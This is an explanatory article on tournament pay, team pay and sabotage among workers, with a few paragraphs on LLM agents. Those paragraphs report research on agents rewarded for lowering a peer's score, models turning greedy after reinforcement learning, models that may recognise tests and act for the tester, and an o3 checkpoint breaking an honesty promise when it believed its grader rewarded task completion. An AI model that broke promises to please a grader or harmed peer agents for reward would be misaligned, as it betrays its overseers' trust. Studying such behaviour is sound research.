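# Tournament Pay, Team Pay and Sabotage in Organizations and Among AI Agents

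## What are tournaments, team pay and sabotage?

An organization that wants effort from its members has to decide what their pay will depend on. In a tournament, pay depends on rank. The organization fixes the prizes in advance, and whoever produces the most wins the largest. Under team pay, members share a sum that grows with the whole group's output. Economists define sabotage as a costly act by which one member lowers another's output, or the record of it, in order to gain. A member can gain from a colleague's failure under rank pay but loses money from it under team pay, so economists who study one arrangement usually discuss the other too. They developed the theory of both in the late 1970s and the 1980s, with firms as the subject. Computer scientists have since begun to build the same arrangements among LLM agents, which are large language models that choose actions over several steps,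 often with tools and alongside other agents.

### Principals, agents and hidden effort

Economists call the party that sets the reward the principal and the party that does the work the agent. The usual example is an employer and an employee. Their relationship is difficult because they want different things and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a plain account of contract theory published when Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the economics prize. A fixed salary would be enough if they wanted the same things, and a principal who could see every action could simply pay for the right ones. The combination of conflicting interests and incomplete observation creates a problem called moral hazard.

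The hidden part is usually effort, which means anything that raises output but is costly to the agent, such as speed, care, attention or, for a machine, computation. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, models each possible action as a cost to the agent and a probability distribution over output. The principal sees only the resulting output, so a poor result may mean low effort or bad luck. Economists judge an arrangement as a whole by its surplus, which is the value of the output minus the cost of effort and of any sabotage. This calculation leaves out how the pay is divided between the parties.

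### Four ways to pay two packers

For *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, Dugar and Kamei (2025) ran tournaments among professional vegetable packers in rural West Bengal, with prizes that depended on the quantity and quality of what each person packed. In a simpler, invented example, Asha packs 30 crates in a shift and Bina packs 26. Their employer could spend the same $112 in four ways.

| Scheme | Rule | Asha | Bina | Effect of one more crate from Bina |
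|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | $56 a shift | $56 | $56 | None |
| Piece rate | $2 for each crate of one's own | $60 | $52 | Bina gains $2 |
| Tournament | $70 for the higher count, $42 for the lower | $70 | $42 | None, unless it changes the order |
| Team pay | Each takes half of $2 a crate on the joint total | $56 | $56 | Both gain $1 |

The flat wage and team pay happen to give the same amounts here and differ only in the last column. Under the flat wage, Bina's extra crate brings her nothing. Under team pay, she gets half of its value and Asha gets the other half without doing any of the extra work. This leads to free riding, which means working less because the effort is one's own while the benefit is shared. Holmström showed in 1982 that effort will generally be too low when a team divides its whole income among its members.

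The tournament has a prize spread of $28, the difference between the winner's and the loser's prize. Lazear and Rosen (1979) brought tournaments into labor economics with *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, which uses the tennis match as its prototype. The players know both prizes before they start, and the margin of victory doesn't affect what either earns. Asha would earn the same $70 with 27 crates as with 50.

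Economists predict what people will do under such rules by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one can gain by changing only their own. Suppose that Asha and Bina both pack nothing and the employer tosses a coin for the prizes. Each can expect $56 on average. But if Bina packs a single crate, she gets $70 for certain, so she will pack it unless she would give up more than $14 to avoid the effort. Packing nothing is therefore not an equilibrium, even though both packers might prefer it to a shift spent competing hard. To keep to it, they would have to collude, which means reaching an understanding at the employer's expense and then resisting the temptation to break it.

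Equilibrium describes incentives, so an outcome can be an equilibrium without being good. For example, a shift in which both packers work hard and also spoil each other's crates can be an equilibrium if neither would gain by stopping first.

### Sabotage and its neighbors

The standard definition of sabotage comes from *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989), which argues that firms that compare workers with one another may do well to narrow their pay gaps. It defines sabotage as "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the ...". Labor writers of the early twentieth century had used the word for workers deliberately slowing down in response to low wages, which harmed the employer. In Lazear's sense the victim is a fellow worker, and the employer suffers only because output falls.

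Lazear's wording leaves out the motive. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic literature, adds the condition that the saboteur expects a material benefit. This separates sabotage from punishment and spite, which can look just like it. A person who punishes a colleague is responding to a broken norm or an unfair act, often without expecting to profit. A spiteful person enjoys the damage itself, as in "money-burning" experiments, where people destroy other participants' earnings although they gain nothing by it.

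Cheating is harder to distinguish from sabotage. It usually distorts the cheater's own performance, as when an athlete takes a banned drug, and in those cases it is not sabotage. But some acts are both cheating and sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention the claim that the boxer Sonny Liston fought Muhammad Ali with an irritant on his gloves, which would have broken the rules and hurt Ali's performance.

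Motives are rarely visible in data. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), students prepared letters and envelopes for half an hour, then counted and rated one another's piles. In one version, the most productive student won a $25 bonus, but only the supervisor's assessment counted toward it, so students could not gain by marking a rival down. They still marked rivals down by almost one envelope compared with a postal worker's independent assessment, though the difference was only just significant at the 10 percent level. If the difference is real, it reflects spite or an unthinking reaction to competition, and an experimenter who counted every unfair rating as sabotage would overstate how much students sabotaged rivals to win the prize.

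Harmful acts also vary in severity, and the mildest is just withholding help. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe sabotage as the opposite of help, and they cite reports that staff at Microsoft, whose review system ranked employees against each other, kept information from colleagues to stop them from getting ahead. Withholding help may take no effort and may even save some, so it is a borderline case under Lazear's definition and is better thought of as the behavior closest to sabotage.

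Another form of sabotage is false peer rating, which lowers a rival's measured output without removing any envelopes from the box. Carpenter and colleagues let students underrate the quality of a rival's work or undercount it. They expected more underrating because quality, unlike a count, is a matter of opinion. Dugar and Kamei's packers could do the same two things whenever peers assessed the work.

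A more extreme form of sabotage is interfering with the means of production. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013), another overview, repeats a magazine editor's story about a friend who won a promotion after breaking into the office message system, tampering with the shared software and altering colleagues' appointment calendars. Carpenter and colleagues call destroying finished work one of the most extreme forms, yet it is the one they say most laboratory experiments represent. Spoiling a crate reduces surplus immediately, whereas a false rating at first only moves money from one packer to another, and it reduces output later if people who expect unfair ratings stop trying.

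### The peer weight

For two agents, a single formula is enough to compare these pay schemes:

reward = a × own output + b × colleague's output

Adding a fixed sum to the reward does not change anything that follows. The peer weight, b, is how much an agent's reward changes when a colleague's output rises by one unit. In the packing shed, the flat wage has a = 0 and b = 0, the piece rate has a = 2 and b = 0, and team pay has a = 1 and b = 1.

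Finding a and b for the tournament takes one more step, because pay jumps from $42 to $70 for the winner and is flat on either side of that jump. Neither packer knows who will win until the shift is over. Lazear and Rosen treat output as the worker's own contribution plus luck, so the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two packers' contributions. Suppose the packers are about level, and changing the gap by one crate changes the chance of winning by five percentage points. Packing another crate then raises Bina's expected pay by 0.05 × $28 = $1.40, and another crate from Asha lowers it by $1.40. So a = 1.40 and b = −1.40, and Bina gains as much when a crate disappears from Asha's pile as when she packs another one herself.

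Now give Bina ten minutes in which she could spoil one of Asha's crates or help Asha fill one.

- With b below zero, as in the tournament, spoiling the crate earns her $1.40 and helping loses her the same amount. The scheme rewards harm.
- With b equal to zero, as under the piece rate, Asha's output makes no difference to her. Since ten minutes of her time are worth something, she will neither spoil nor help.
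- With b above zero, as under team pay, helping earns her $1 and spoiling loses her $1. The scheme rewards help.

The sign of b shows only whether someone has a motive for sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler count the effort of sabotage, the trouble of hiding it and the punishment for getting caught among its costs, and any of these may exceed $1.40.

Kambhampati sorts contracts the same way. Pay that does not vary with others' output is independent performance evaluation, pay that falls with it is relative, and pay that rises with it is joint. Real contracts often mix these types. Kambhampati cites a study of 3,795 salespeople at one company, of whom 3,287 had contracts that gave a weight of 0.7 to a function of individual sales and 0.3 to a function of group sales. Both functions were increasing, so the peer weight was never negative, but they also had bends and jumps, so the peer weight varied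 with how close a person or group was to target. The formula with a constant b is best read as describing small changes around a given point.

Machine-learning researchers use a similar classification. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) divides settings into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive. Agents share a common reward in cooperative settings, their rewards sum to zero in competitive ones, and their individual rewards allow both motives in mixed-motive ones. In the formula, a common reward means b = a. The two agents' rewards add up to (a + b) times their joint output, which is zero at every level of output when b = −a.

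In an early experiment, *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), two programs learned to play a paddle-and-ball video game. A player who missed the ball always lost one point, and the other player received ρ points. The experimenters moved between these extremes by varying ρ from −1 to +1. At +1, a player gained a point when the opponent missed. At −1, both players lost a point after any miss, so the best plan was to keep the ball in play. If output means balls not missed, the peer weight is −ρ.

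Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, used a comparable dial with LLM agents. Each of two agents had to get a software release through a shared system before a deadline, and its reward was

(1 − λ) × own score + λ × (50 + (own score − peer's score) / 2).

Collecting terms gives a weight of 1 − λ/2 on the agent's own score and −λ/2 on the peer's score. At λ = 0, the reward is equivalent to a piece rate. At λ = 1, the weights are ½ and −½, so lowering the peer's score from 100 to 0 adds 50 points to the agent's reward.

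### What "reward" means for an AI agent

Bina can spend her $70, but nothing happened to the model in Kanchi's experiment when it won or lost points. Those points were a stated payoff, meaning that the instructions tell the agent how it will be scored and the agent may or may not act on that information. With a training reward, used in reinforcement learning, the developer's software scores the model's behavior and adjusts its internal parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely, and the scoring rule doesn't have to appear in the model's instructions.

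Models can interpret a stated payoff correctly and still not act on it. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), agents chose between taking a safe local reward and paying to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. When asked, the models identified which option earned them more almost without error. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, behaved like a textbook agent, never paying when it was slightly unprofitable and always paying when it was slightly profitable. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, paid in 97.9 percent of the cases where doing so left it worse off, and in its written reasons it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. A negative b in the instructions may have very little effect on a model like that.

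Training can remove such scruples. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had several open models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by exploiting the other but both do worse if both try it. The models started out more cooperative than pure self-interest would suggest, but drifted to greedy play after reinforcement learning on their own payoffs. In another game, which involved dividing coins, the researchers also trained models on the sum of both players' payoffs, and these models learned to cooperate. Testing the untrained models would have been a poor way to predict either result.

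A training reward does not necessarily become a model's goal, either. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can score well throughout long training without any internal notion of reward. They tested how far a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader, the process that scores it, will reward. They trained copies of the same model on synthetic documents that described opposite grader preferences, because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt, or recognize a test and behave as it thinks the tester wants. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke an explicit promise of honesty 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewarded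 honesty. An earlier version from the same run broke the promise 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively.

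## Why pay people by rank at all?

A tournament, unlike a piece rate, gives Bina a stake in Asha's failure, so an employer needs a reason to choose one. Lazear and Rosen found that paying by rank need not reduce effort. If workers are equally able and indifferent to risk, the right prizes lead them to work exactly as hard as they would under the best piece rate. The case for or against tournaments then depends on what this simple model leaves out, such as the cost of measuring output, bad luck that affects everyone, and differences in ability.

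### From prizes to effort

Two workers compete, and the winner receives a prize W₁ while the loser receives a prize W₂. As in the packing shed, output is effort plus luck, and luck averages zero. Lazear and Rosen were mostly thinking of skills people build over a career, but the same algebra applies to effort on a single job.

The first worker wins if the lead in effort, e₁ − e₂, is greater than the rival's advantage in luck, so we can write the chance of winning as G(e₁ − e₂). If effort e costs the worker C(e), the expected payoff is

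W₂ + G(e₁ − e₂) × (W₁ − W₂) − C(e₁).

The loser's prize is certain, and the worker adds the prize spread to it with probability G. A little more effort raises G at the rate g(e₁ − e₂), where g is the probability density of the difference in luck. The worker keeps adding effort until the gain from a little more equals its cost:

(W₁ − W₂) × g(e₁ − e₂) = marginal cost of effort.

The second worker faces the same condition with the gap reversed. Luck is as likely to favor one as the other, so g is the same for a lead as for an equally large deficit. Both workers therefore have the same marginal cost, which means that they choose the same effort, and the gap between them is zero:

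prize spread × g(0) = marginal cost of effort.

The number g(0) reflects how often the contest is close enough for a little extra output to decide it. In equilibrium both workers try equally hard to get ahead, so the winner is determined by luck. The prizes affect how hard they work only through the spread between them. Adding $20 to both prizes would make the job more attractive but would not change anyone's effort after taking it.

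### A worked example

Suppose a unit of output is worth $10, effort e costs e²/2 dollars, and the difference in luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 units. The marginal cost of effort is then e, so surplus is greatest at e = 10, where one more unit costs what it is worth. At that effort, each worker produces $100 of output on average at a cost of $50, leaving a surplus of $50.

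A piece rate of $10 achieves this directly. In the tournament, g(0) is 1/(5√(2π)), or about 0.08, so one more unit of output raises the chance of winning by about eight percentage points. For those eight points to be worth $10, the spread has to be about $125. Lazear and Rosen assume that firms compete for workers until expected pay equals expected revenue, which is $200 for the pair. The two prizes must therefore add up to $200 and differ by about $125, which makes them about $163 and $37. Each worker can expect $100 in pay, less $50 for the effort, just as under the piece rate.

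| Prize spread | Effort per worker | Value of output | Cost of effort | Surplus per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 8 | $80 | $32 | $48 |
| $125 | 10 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| $150 | 12 | $120 | $72 | $48 |

A wider spread always produces more effort here, but beyond $125 the extra effort costs more than it yields. A firm that offered $150 would lose its workers to a competing firm with a smaller spread. Even at $125, destroying a unit of the rival's output is worth $10 to a worker.

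Lazear and Rosen note that the two prizes amount to a salary of $100 plus a fair bet of about $63 against the other worker. Neither prize matches what its recipient produced. They used this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day they become president, even though their skills have not. The president's salary is also meant to motivate people who still hope to get the job.

### Why luck has to matter

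This equilibrium disappears if luck plays too small a role. Suppose the standard deviation in the example falls from 5 units to 1. An extra unit of output now raises the chance of winning by about 40 percentage points, so a spread of $25 is enough, and the prizes become roughly $112.50 and $87.50. A worker who matches a rival's effort of 10 still expects $100 in pay, or $50 after subtracting the cost of effort. A worker who does nothing will almost certainly lose but still gets $87.50, so matching the rival is no longer the best choice.

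Both workers would therefore rather idle than compete. But if both idle, either could almost certainly win with an effort of 3, which costs $4.50 and adds about $12.50 to expected pay. So no pair of fixed effort levels is stable. In this example, the efficient equilibrium breaks down once the standard deviation falls from the original 5 to about 4.

*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) gives conditions under which an equilibrium exists for any number of players, and these too require luck to be sufficiently spread out. It also examines how to divide a fixed budget among ranks to get the most effort. When luck follows something like a normal distribution, the best plan is to give everything to the winner. But in some fields, such as the sale of creative work, a few people get extremely lucky. The leader is then usually so far ahead that more effort by anyone else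 rarely changes who comes first, so sharing the money among several ranks produces more effort. In the most extreme cases, the best plan is to reward everyone except the person who comes last.

### Reasons to prefer rank

So far the tournament has only matched the piece rate. One advantage of a tournament is that ranking people is often cheaper than measuring their output. A board may be fairly sure that one manager is better than another without being able to put a dollar value on either one's work. Lazear and Rosen suggest that this is why salespeople, whose output is easy to count, typically earn piece rates while executives compete for promotion.

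Paying by rank also removes the effect of luck that everyone shares. If a broken conveyor costs Asha and Bina five crates each, the piece rate cuts both their earnings, but their ranking stays the same. Whether this makes pay safer depends on how large the shared shocks are. In the worked example, each worker's own luck has a standard deviation of about 3.5 units, so pay under the piece rate has a standard deviation of about $35. Tournament pay is riskier, because it is always $63 above or below the average. But if output also depends on a shared shock with a standard deviation of more than about 5.2 units, the piece rate becomes riskier.

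Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, worked out this trade-off for any number of identical workers who dislike risk and an employer who is indifferent to it. The employer sees each worker's output, but not how much of it came from effort, personal luck or the shared shock. They compared the best tournament with the best individual contracts, in which pay depends only on a worker's own output.

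- Without a shared shock, individual contracts win. The employer can take any tournament and replace it with a contract under which each level of output brings the same average satisfaction that it would have brought in the tournament. Workers have the same reason to work but no longer bear the risk of a rival's luck, so the employer can pay them less on average.
- If the shared shock is unpredictable enough, the tournament does at least as well, and strictly better whenever a tournament is worth running at all. A worker's own output then reveals so little about effort that the best individual contract is flat pay.
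- With enough workers, the tournament does almost as well as the best contract available to an employer who could observe the shock directly. In a large group, a worker's rank is a very accurate guide to what that worker produced apart from the shock.

The employer also doesn't need to know how likely the shocks are to design the best tournament. But Green and Stokey assume that a shock adds or subtracts the same amount for everyone, and they compare tournaments only with contracts that ignore other workers. Tournaments are an extreme form of relative pay and ignore how far apart people finished. Green and Stokey cite Holmström's 1982 result that the group's average output contains everything the employer can learn about the shared shock. Pay could therefore depend on a worker's own output and the group average. Some methods of training language models also compare individual results with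 a group average.

A fixed prize pool also stops the employer from saving money by underreporting output, which matters when only the employer can see what people produced. Under a piece rate of $10, an employer who records nine units when a worker produced ten saves $10. In the tournament, the employer owes $163 and $37 whoever wins. The employer could still give first prize to a favorite, but workers who cannot check the output figures can at least check that the employer paid both prizes. *The Allocation of Rewards in Athletic Contests* (Frick and Simmons, 2007) describes the same feature in sport, where the prize money usually stays the same even if all the leading athletes do extremely well.

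### Where rank does worse

Most people would mind a coin toss between $163 and $37, but the worked example assumed that workers don't. Lazear and Rosen could not find a general rule for which scheme risk-averse workers prefer, even without shared shocks. In one standard case, where people dislike a given gamble equally at every level of wealth, workers always preferred the piece rate. When Lazear and Rosen assumed that richer people mind risk less, the result depended on wealth and the amount of luck involved. In one set of calculations with the same amount of luck, workers with an outside income of 100 preferred the tournament, while those with 25 preferred the piece rate.

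Differences in ability weaken incentives for both the stronger and the weaker worker. If one of them starts five units ahead in the example, the contest is close less often, and the relevant density falls from 0.080 to 0.048. Another unit of output is then worth about $6 to either worker instead of $10. The employer can restore the incentive by widening the spread or by giving the weaker worker a handicap, as in golf, which here would be a five-unit head start. However, Lazear and Rosen show that when the difference in ability is small, firms competing for workers would offer only about half the full handicap. With a larger one, the stronger worker, who contributes more output, would rather compete against equals.

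Handicaps work only if the employer knows who is stronger. If only the workers know, they have no reason to sort themselves honestly. Suppose a second firm employs slightly more capable people, for whom the efficient effort is 12 instead of 10. Its prizes would be about $183 and $57. A less able worker who joined this firm and did nothing could expect about $58, compared with a net $50 from working hard among equals. This is adverse selection, in which a contract attracts people it was not meant for. A tournament that mixes the two types will generally draw too much effort from one and too little from the other. A piece rate avoids the problem because it pays every worker $10 per unit, whoever else the firm employs.

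Lazear and Rosen conclude that firms running tournaments need credentials or past results to decide whom to admit. Frick and Simmons describe a similar practice in professional golf, where most tournaments on the main American tour admit 144 or 156 players, chosen largely for their earlier performance.

### Do larger prizes raise effort in practice?

Golf offers unusually good data because organizers publish the prizes and every player has a score. Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1988), in *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?*, studied the 1984 American men's tour. Tournaments there differed in total prize money but divided it among the ranks in nearly the same proportions, so a larger purse also meant a larger spread. After adjusting for the course, the weather and the quality of the players, Ehrenberg and Bognanno found that another $100,000 in prize money was associated with scores about 1.1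 strokes lower over four rounds. Almost none of the improvement came in the first two rounds. They attribute this to fatigue, which makes concentrating take more effort late in a tournament, when money can therefore make a difference.

They also looked at the final round on its own, because moving up a place is worth much more to a player near the top than to one in the middle. Players with more at stake did score better, but only if they were already guaranteed entry to the following year's tournaments. The others may have cared less about the day's prizes than about qualifying. *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited* (Ehrenberg and Bognanno, 1990) found similar results in data from the 1987 European tour.

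Later work on golf is less consistent. Sommers and Matthews (2001), in *Do PGA Tournaments Have Perverse Incentive Effects?*, applied the same approach to the 2000 American tour and found that larger purses went with worse scores, even when they left out every tournament that Tiger Woods had entered. Melton and Zorn (2000), in *An empirical test of tournament theory*, studied the tour for older players, where nobody is eliminated halfway through, so the data include everyone who started. They again found that prizes improve performance. None of these studies is an experiment, because organizers choose the purses, and the richest events may be harder in ways that the statistical adjustments miss.

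Researchers also disagree about whether a dominant competitor discourages everyone else, as one would expect from the model with unequal abilities. According to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons*, the economist Brown found that the better golfers scored nearly one stroke worse when Tiger Woods took part. But Babington, Goerg and Kitchens found little robust evidence of this effect when they repeated the analysis and extended it to women's golf and to men's and women's alpine skiing (*Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, 2017).

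Motor racing suggests that prizes can also be too large. *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems* (Becker and Huselid, 1992) compared 28 stock-car races from 1990. Drivers performed better when the gap between the prizes for the top twenty and the rest was wider, but nearly all of the benefit came from widening small gaps to the average. When the gap was already very large, widening it by another $1,000 was associated with over 10 percent more laps under caution, when cars must slow down while the track is cleared. This is weak evidence because there were so few races, but it is consistent with drivers taking more dangerous risks when there is more to win.

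Becker and Huselid also point out a difficulty with all such tests. Tournaments should be most useful where individual output is hard to measure, yet researchers can test their effect on output only where they can measure it.

Chicken farming is closer to ordinary work than golf. Processing companies in the United States contract with growers to raise the birds, and often pay them based on their performance relative to other growers. Knoeber and Thurman (1994), in *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, found that raising or lowering all the prizes by the same amount did not affect performance, as the model predicts. The companies also handicapped growers of unequal ability or avoided mixing them, and the better growers chose less risky strategies.

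Many growers nevertheless dislike the system. *Regulating Broiler Contracts* attributes much of their discontent to the risk of being compared with an unusually strong group. *The league composition effect in tournaments with heterogeneous players* (Levy and Vukina, 2004) concludes that piece rates are better for welfare when the same unequal growers stay in a group for long enough. But according to *Regulating Broiler Contracts*, banning tournaments would not necessarily help growers. If companies had to use fixed performance standards instead and nothing else changed, growers could lose some protection against shared bad luck without being better off overall.

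## When does it pay to harm a rival?

At the $125 prize spread in the worked example, a worker gains as much from destroying a unit of the rival's output as from producing one, but workers in Lazear and Rosen's model cannot destroy output. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit Dye and Lazear with adding destructive behavior to the theory. *The Trouble with Tournaments* (Dye, 1984) listed several weaknesses of paying by rank, including the risk that workers agree to slack off. Lazear worked out how sabotage changes the best choice of prizes.

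### Adding sabotage to the payoff

Chowdhury and Gürtler write the expected payoff of contestant i as

w₂ + pᵢ(e, s) × Δw − cᵢ(eᵢ, sᵢ).

Here w₂ is the loser's prize, Δw is the prize spread and pᵢ is the chance that i wins. That chance depends on everyone's effort, e, and everyone's sabotage, s, but i pays only for i's own. A contestant with several rivals can treat each of them differently, so sᵢⱼ stands for the sabotage that i directs at j. The contestant adds to it until

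Δw × (rise in pᵢ from a little more sᵢⱼ) = marginal cost of sᵢⱼ.

The condition for effort has the same form, with the same factor Δw. An employer who widens the spread to get more effort therefore also raises the reward for sabotage. If even the first bit of sabotage would leave a contestant worse off, the contestant does none.

Suppose each unit of sabotage in the worked example removes one unit of the rival's output, and s units cost the saboteur s² dollars. The marginal cost of sabotage is then 2s, compared with e for effort, so each worker chooses half as much sabotage as effort. At the old spread of $125, effort is still 10 and sabotage is 5. Each worker makes ten units and loses five, leaving output worth $50. The effort costs $50 and the sabotage another $25, so the surplus of $50 per worker becomes a loss of $25.

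| Prize spread | Effort | Sabotage | Value of remaining output | Cost of effort and sabotage | Surplus per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $42 | 3.3 | 1.7 | $16.67 | $8.33 | $8.33 |
| $84 | 6.7 | 3.3 | $33.33 | $33.33 | $0 |
| $125 | 10 | 5 | $50 | $75 | −$25 |

The workers would not keep up the behavior in the last row. Each spends $75 on an even chance of an extra $125, so either would do better to do nothing and take the loser's prize. In this example, that happens once the spread passes about $100, and no steady pattern of work is possible beyond that point.

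### The case for narrower pay gaps

The best spread is now about $42, a third of what it was. Personnel managers had long defended narrow pay gaps as good for harmony, but Lazear pointed out that better workers may resent them, so the effect on morale could go either way. His own argument, which doesn't depend on morale, is that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, a narrower gap gives them less reason to harm each other. Up to a point, the firm gains more from this than it loses in effort. The argument applies only to people who compete with one another, so it doesn't cover pay gaps between, say, drivers and accountants.

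Narrowing the gap is a poor substitute for preventing sabotage. The $42 tournament yields a sixth of the $50 surplus that a piece rate would produce if the employer could count each worker's output. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite Drago and Turnbull, who recommend giving up tournaments where sabotage is a serious threat. Others have argued for equal pay.

An employer who can make sabotage costlier can offer a larger spread without encouraging it. Suppose the employer detects one unit of sabotage in ten and fines the saboteur $50, an expected penalty of $5 a unit. Nobody will then sabotage as long as a unit is worth $5 or less to them. The employer can raise the spread to about $63, which brings effort of 5, no sabotage and a surplus of $37.50. With an expected penalty of $10, the employer can return to the original $125 spread without causing sabotage. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Contests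 with multiplicative sabotage effect*, reach a similar conclusion in a different model: two equal contestants can still reach the efficient outcome if sabotage is costly or ineffective enough.

### Hawks and doves

People differ in how readily they harm a colleague. Lazear called the aggressive ones hawks and the cooperative ones doves, and argued that firms should consider personality when deciding who works together. Suppose that the workers in the example so far are hawks and that doves find sabotage twice as costly. A firm that employs only doves would do best with a prize spread of about $75, which yields a surplus of $22.50 per worker, while a firm of hawks still needs the $42 spread.

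Hawks would not choose the hawks' firm on their own, though. If each firm pays out everything it earns, a hawk nets about $8 among other hawks. In the doves' firm, the same hawk would beat a dove about 61 percent of the time and net about $29, while the dove's net pay would drop to about $16. The doves' firm therefore has to screen its applicants, but Chowdhury and Gürtler note that any assessment of personality will be far from perfect.

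Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, extended Lazear's model and found that a workplace that mixes hawks and doves produces nothing. This result depends on their assumption that hawks find sabotage easier by exactly the same factor as doves find work easier. They also surveyed 1,861 white-collar employees in five Japanese industries. Among employees in their thirties, pay varied less in industries where more of them were hawkish (a correlation of −0.51), but among those in their forties it varied more (+0.71). They infer that large Japanese firms compress the pay of younger workers to prevent sabotage. Five industries are too few data points to support much of a conclusion, and the survey questions measured ambition, such as expecting a promotion, more than willingness to do harm.

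If winning promotions takes some ruthlessness, hawks will fill the upper ranks, where sabotage may do the most damage. Amegashie takes this as a reason to pay senior managers for their own results instead of their rank. Lazear also suggested keeping competitors physically apart. Before AT&T's breakup, its president usually came from one of the subsidiaries, and competition among people at head office seemed to involve more sabotage.

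### Who gets attacked

In most models, a contestant with two or more rivals targets the strongest. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, explains why. Suppose three workers face the same luck as in the worked example, but one is expected to produce 12 units and the others 10 each. A weaker worker who destroys one unit of the strongest worker's output raises their own chance of winning by about 4.4 percentage points. Destroying a unit of the other weaker worker's output raises it by only about 2.6 points, because the saboteur must still beat the strongest worker to win.

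Sabotaging the stronger rivals tends to even out everyone's chances. In Münster's simplest case, each unit of sabotage removes a fixed amount of output, and a saboteur can switch targets at no extra cost. If one rival were more likely to win than another, the saboteur would gain by shifting sabotage from the less likely winner to the more likely one. The switching stops only when everyone is equally likely to win, so the tournament becomes a lottery and the employer learns nothing from it about who is best. This can happen even when the contestants are quite unequal. In one example with three contestants, the weakest has costs two and a half times as high as the others' and still wins a third of the time. But if one contestant is far better than the rest, even sabotage by all the others may not close the gap.

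Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also found that more capable people attract more attacks, and that the most capable may not have the best chance of promotion. In his model, some contestants can be better at sabotage than others, and the damage from one attack can depend on how much the victim has already suffered. In Münster's model, by contrast, attacks can shrink a strong worker's lead but cannot reverse it.

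Able people may not enter the tournament if they expect all this. With the quadratic cost of effort in the worked example, a worker who finds any given effort half as costly will work twice as hard, and will bear twice the total cost for the same chance of winning. Münster shows that the most able workers may therefore stay out, leaving the promotion to one of the least able. An employer can keep them by paying everyone a fixed sum for taking part, but this overpays the less able. The result depends on the cost function, and if costs rise steeply enough with effort, greater ability is an advantage.

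Münster suggests that this could explain why some studies of workplace bullying describe the victims as unusually conscientious. Other studies describe victims as vulnerable, which is also consistent with the model. New employees, for example, depend on colleagues for information, so colleagues can easily harm them by withholding it. In the model, contestants who are easier to harm win less often, however good they are at the job.

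Liu and colleagues find that the more productive of two contestants need not suffer more sabotage when its effect is multiplicative, meaning that it removes a share of the rival's output. In a simple case, each player's chance of winning equals that player's share of total output, so only the ratio of their outputs matters. Cutting a rival's output by one percent then improves a player's chance by the same amount whether that player is the favorite or the underdog. The gain is greatest when the two are evenly matched, which fits their finding that sabotage can be worse when the difference in productivity is small.

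The rules of the contest can also redirect the attacks. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe several cases:

- If everyone except the last-placed contestant wins a prize, the weakest become the targets, because the aim is to finish ahead of somebody. Able people then have less reason to stay away.
- In a knockout contest, the strongest semifinalist may sabotage the better player in the other semifinal, hoping to meet the weaker one in the final.
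- In a contest between teams, the best target may be the other side's weakest member. If members' work is complementary and extra effort brings diminishing returns, losing some of that person's contribution hurts the team most.

### Why the threat of sabotage discourages effort

In the worked example, workers who expect sabotage do not work less if the spread is fixed, so the example does not show what economists often call the discouragement effect. A worker who loses five units to sabotage can still raise the chance of winning by about eight percentage points with one more unit, so effort stays at 10. Effort falls to 3.3 only because the employer narrows the spread.

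Small changes to the assumptions bring the effect back. If sabotage spoils a fifth of a worker's output, another unit of effort adds only 0.8 units of output. At the $125 spread this is worth $8 instead of $10, so effort falls to 8. Amegashie considers workers whose costs depend on the sum of effort and sabotage, as if both took time from the same working day. That sum then equals what effort would have been without sabotage, so each unit of sabotage replaces a unit of work. In another of his models, raising the prize above a certain size increases sabotage but not effort.

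The effect can be stronger when a contest has several stages, because good work early on makes a person a target later. In *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, Gürtler and Münster (2010) studied three players who compete over two rounds. In the final round, the others concentrate their sabotage on the leader if they can still catch up. If all three start level, nobody wants that lead, so nobody works or sabotages in the first round. If the players start out unequal, they may instead sabotage an underdog early on to eliminate that rival.

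Ishida (2012), in *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments*, compares the fear that an early lead will attract sabotage to the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because a good result today brings a harder target tomorrow. The possibility of sabotage alone may then prevent efficient effort. Ishida considers a fast track as one remedy, because it settles more of the outcome early and so leaves rivals less to gain from attacking the leader afterward.

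There are also theoretical exceptions. In the model of *Sabotage in team contests*, the discouragement effect disappears for some players, and the possibility of sabotage removes the free riding that otherwise occurs within teams. Discouragement can also be useful if the effort was wasteful. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of employees who spend their time lobbying a superior for promotion. Employees may lobby less if colleagues undermine those who do it. For ordinary work, laboratory experiments have tested whether expecting sabotage reduces effort.

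### More rivals, less sabotage?

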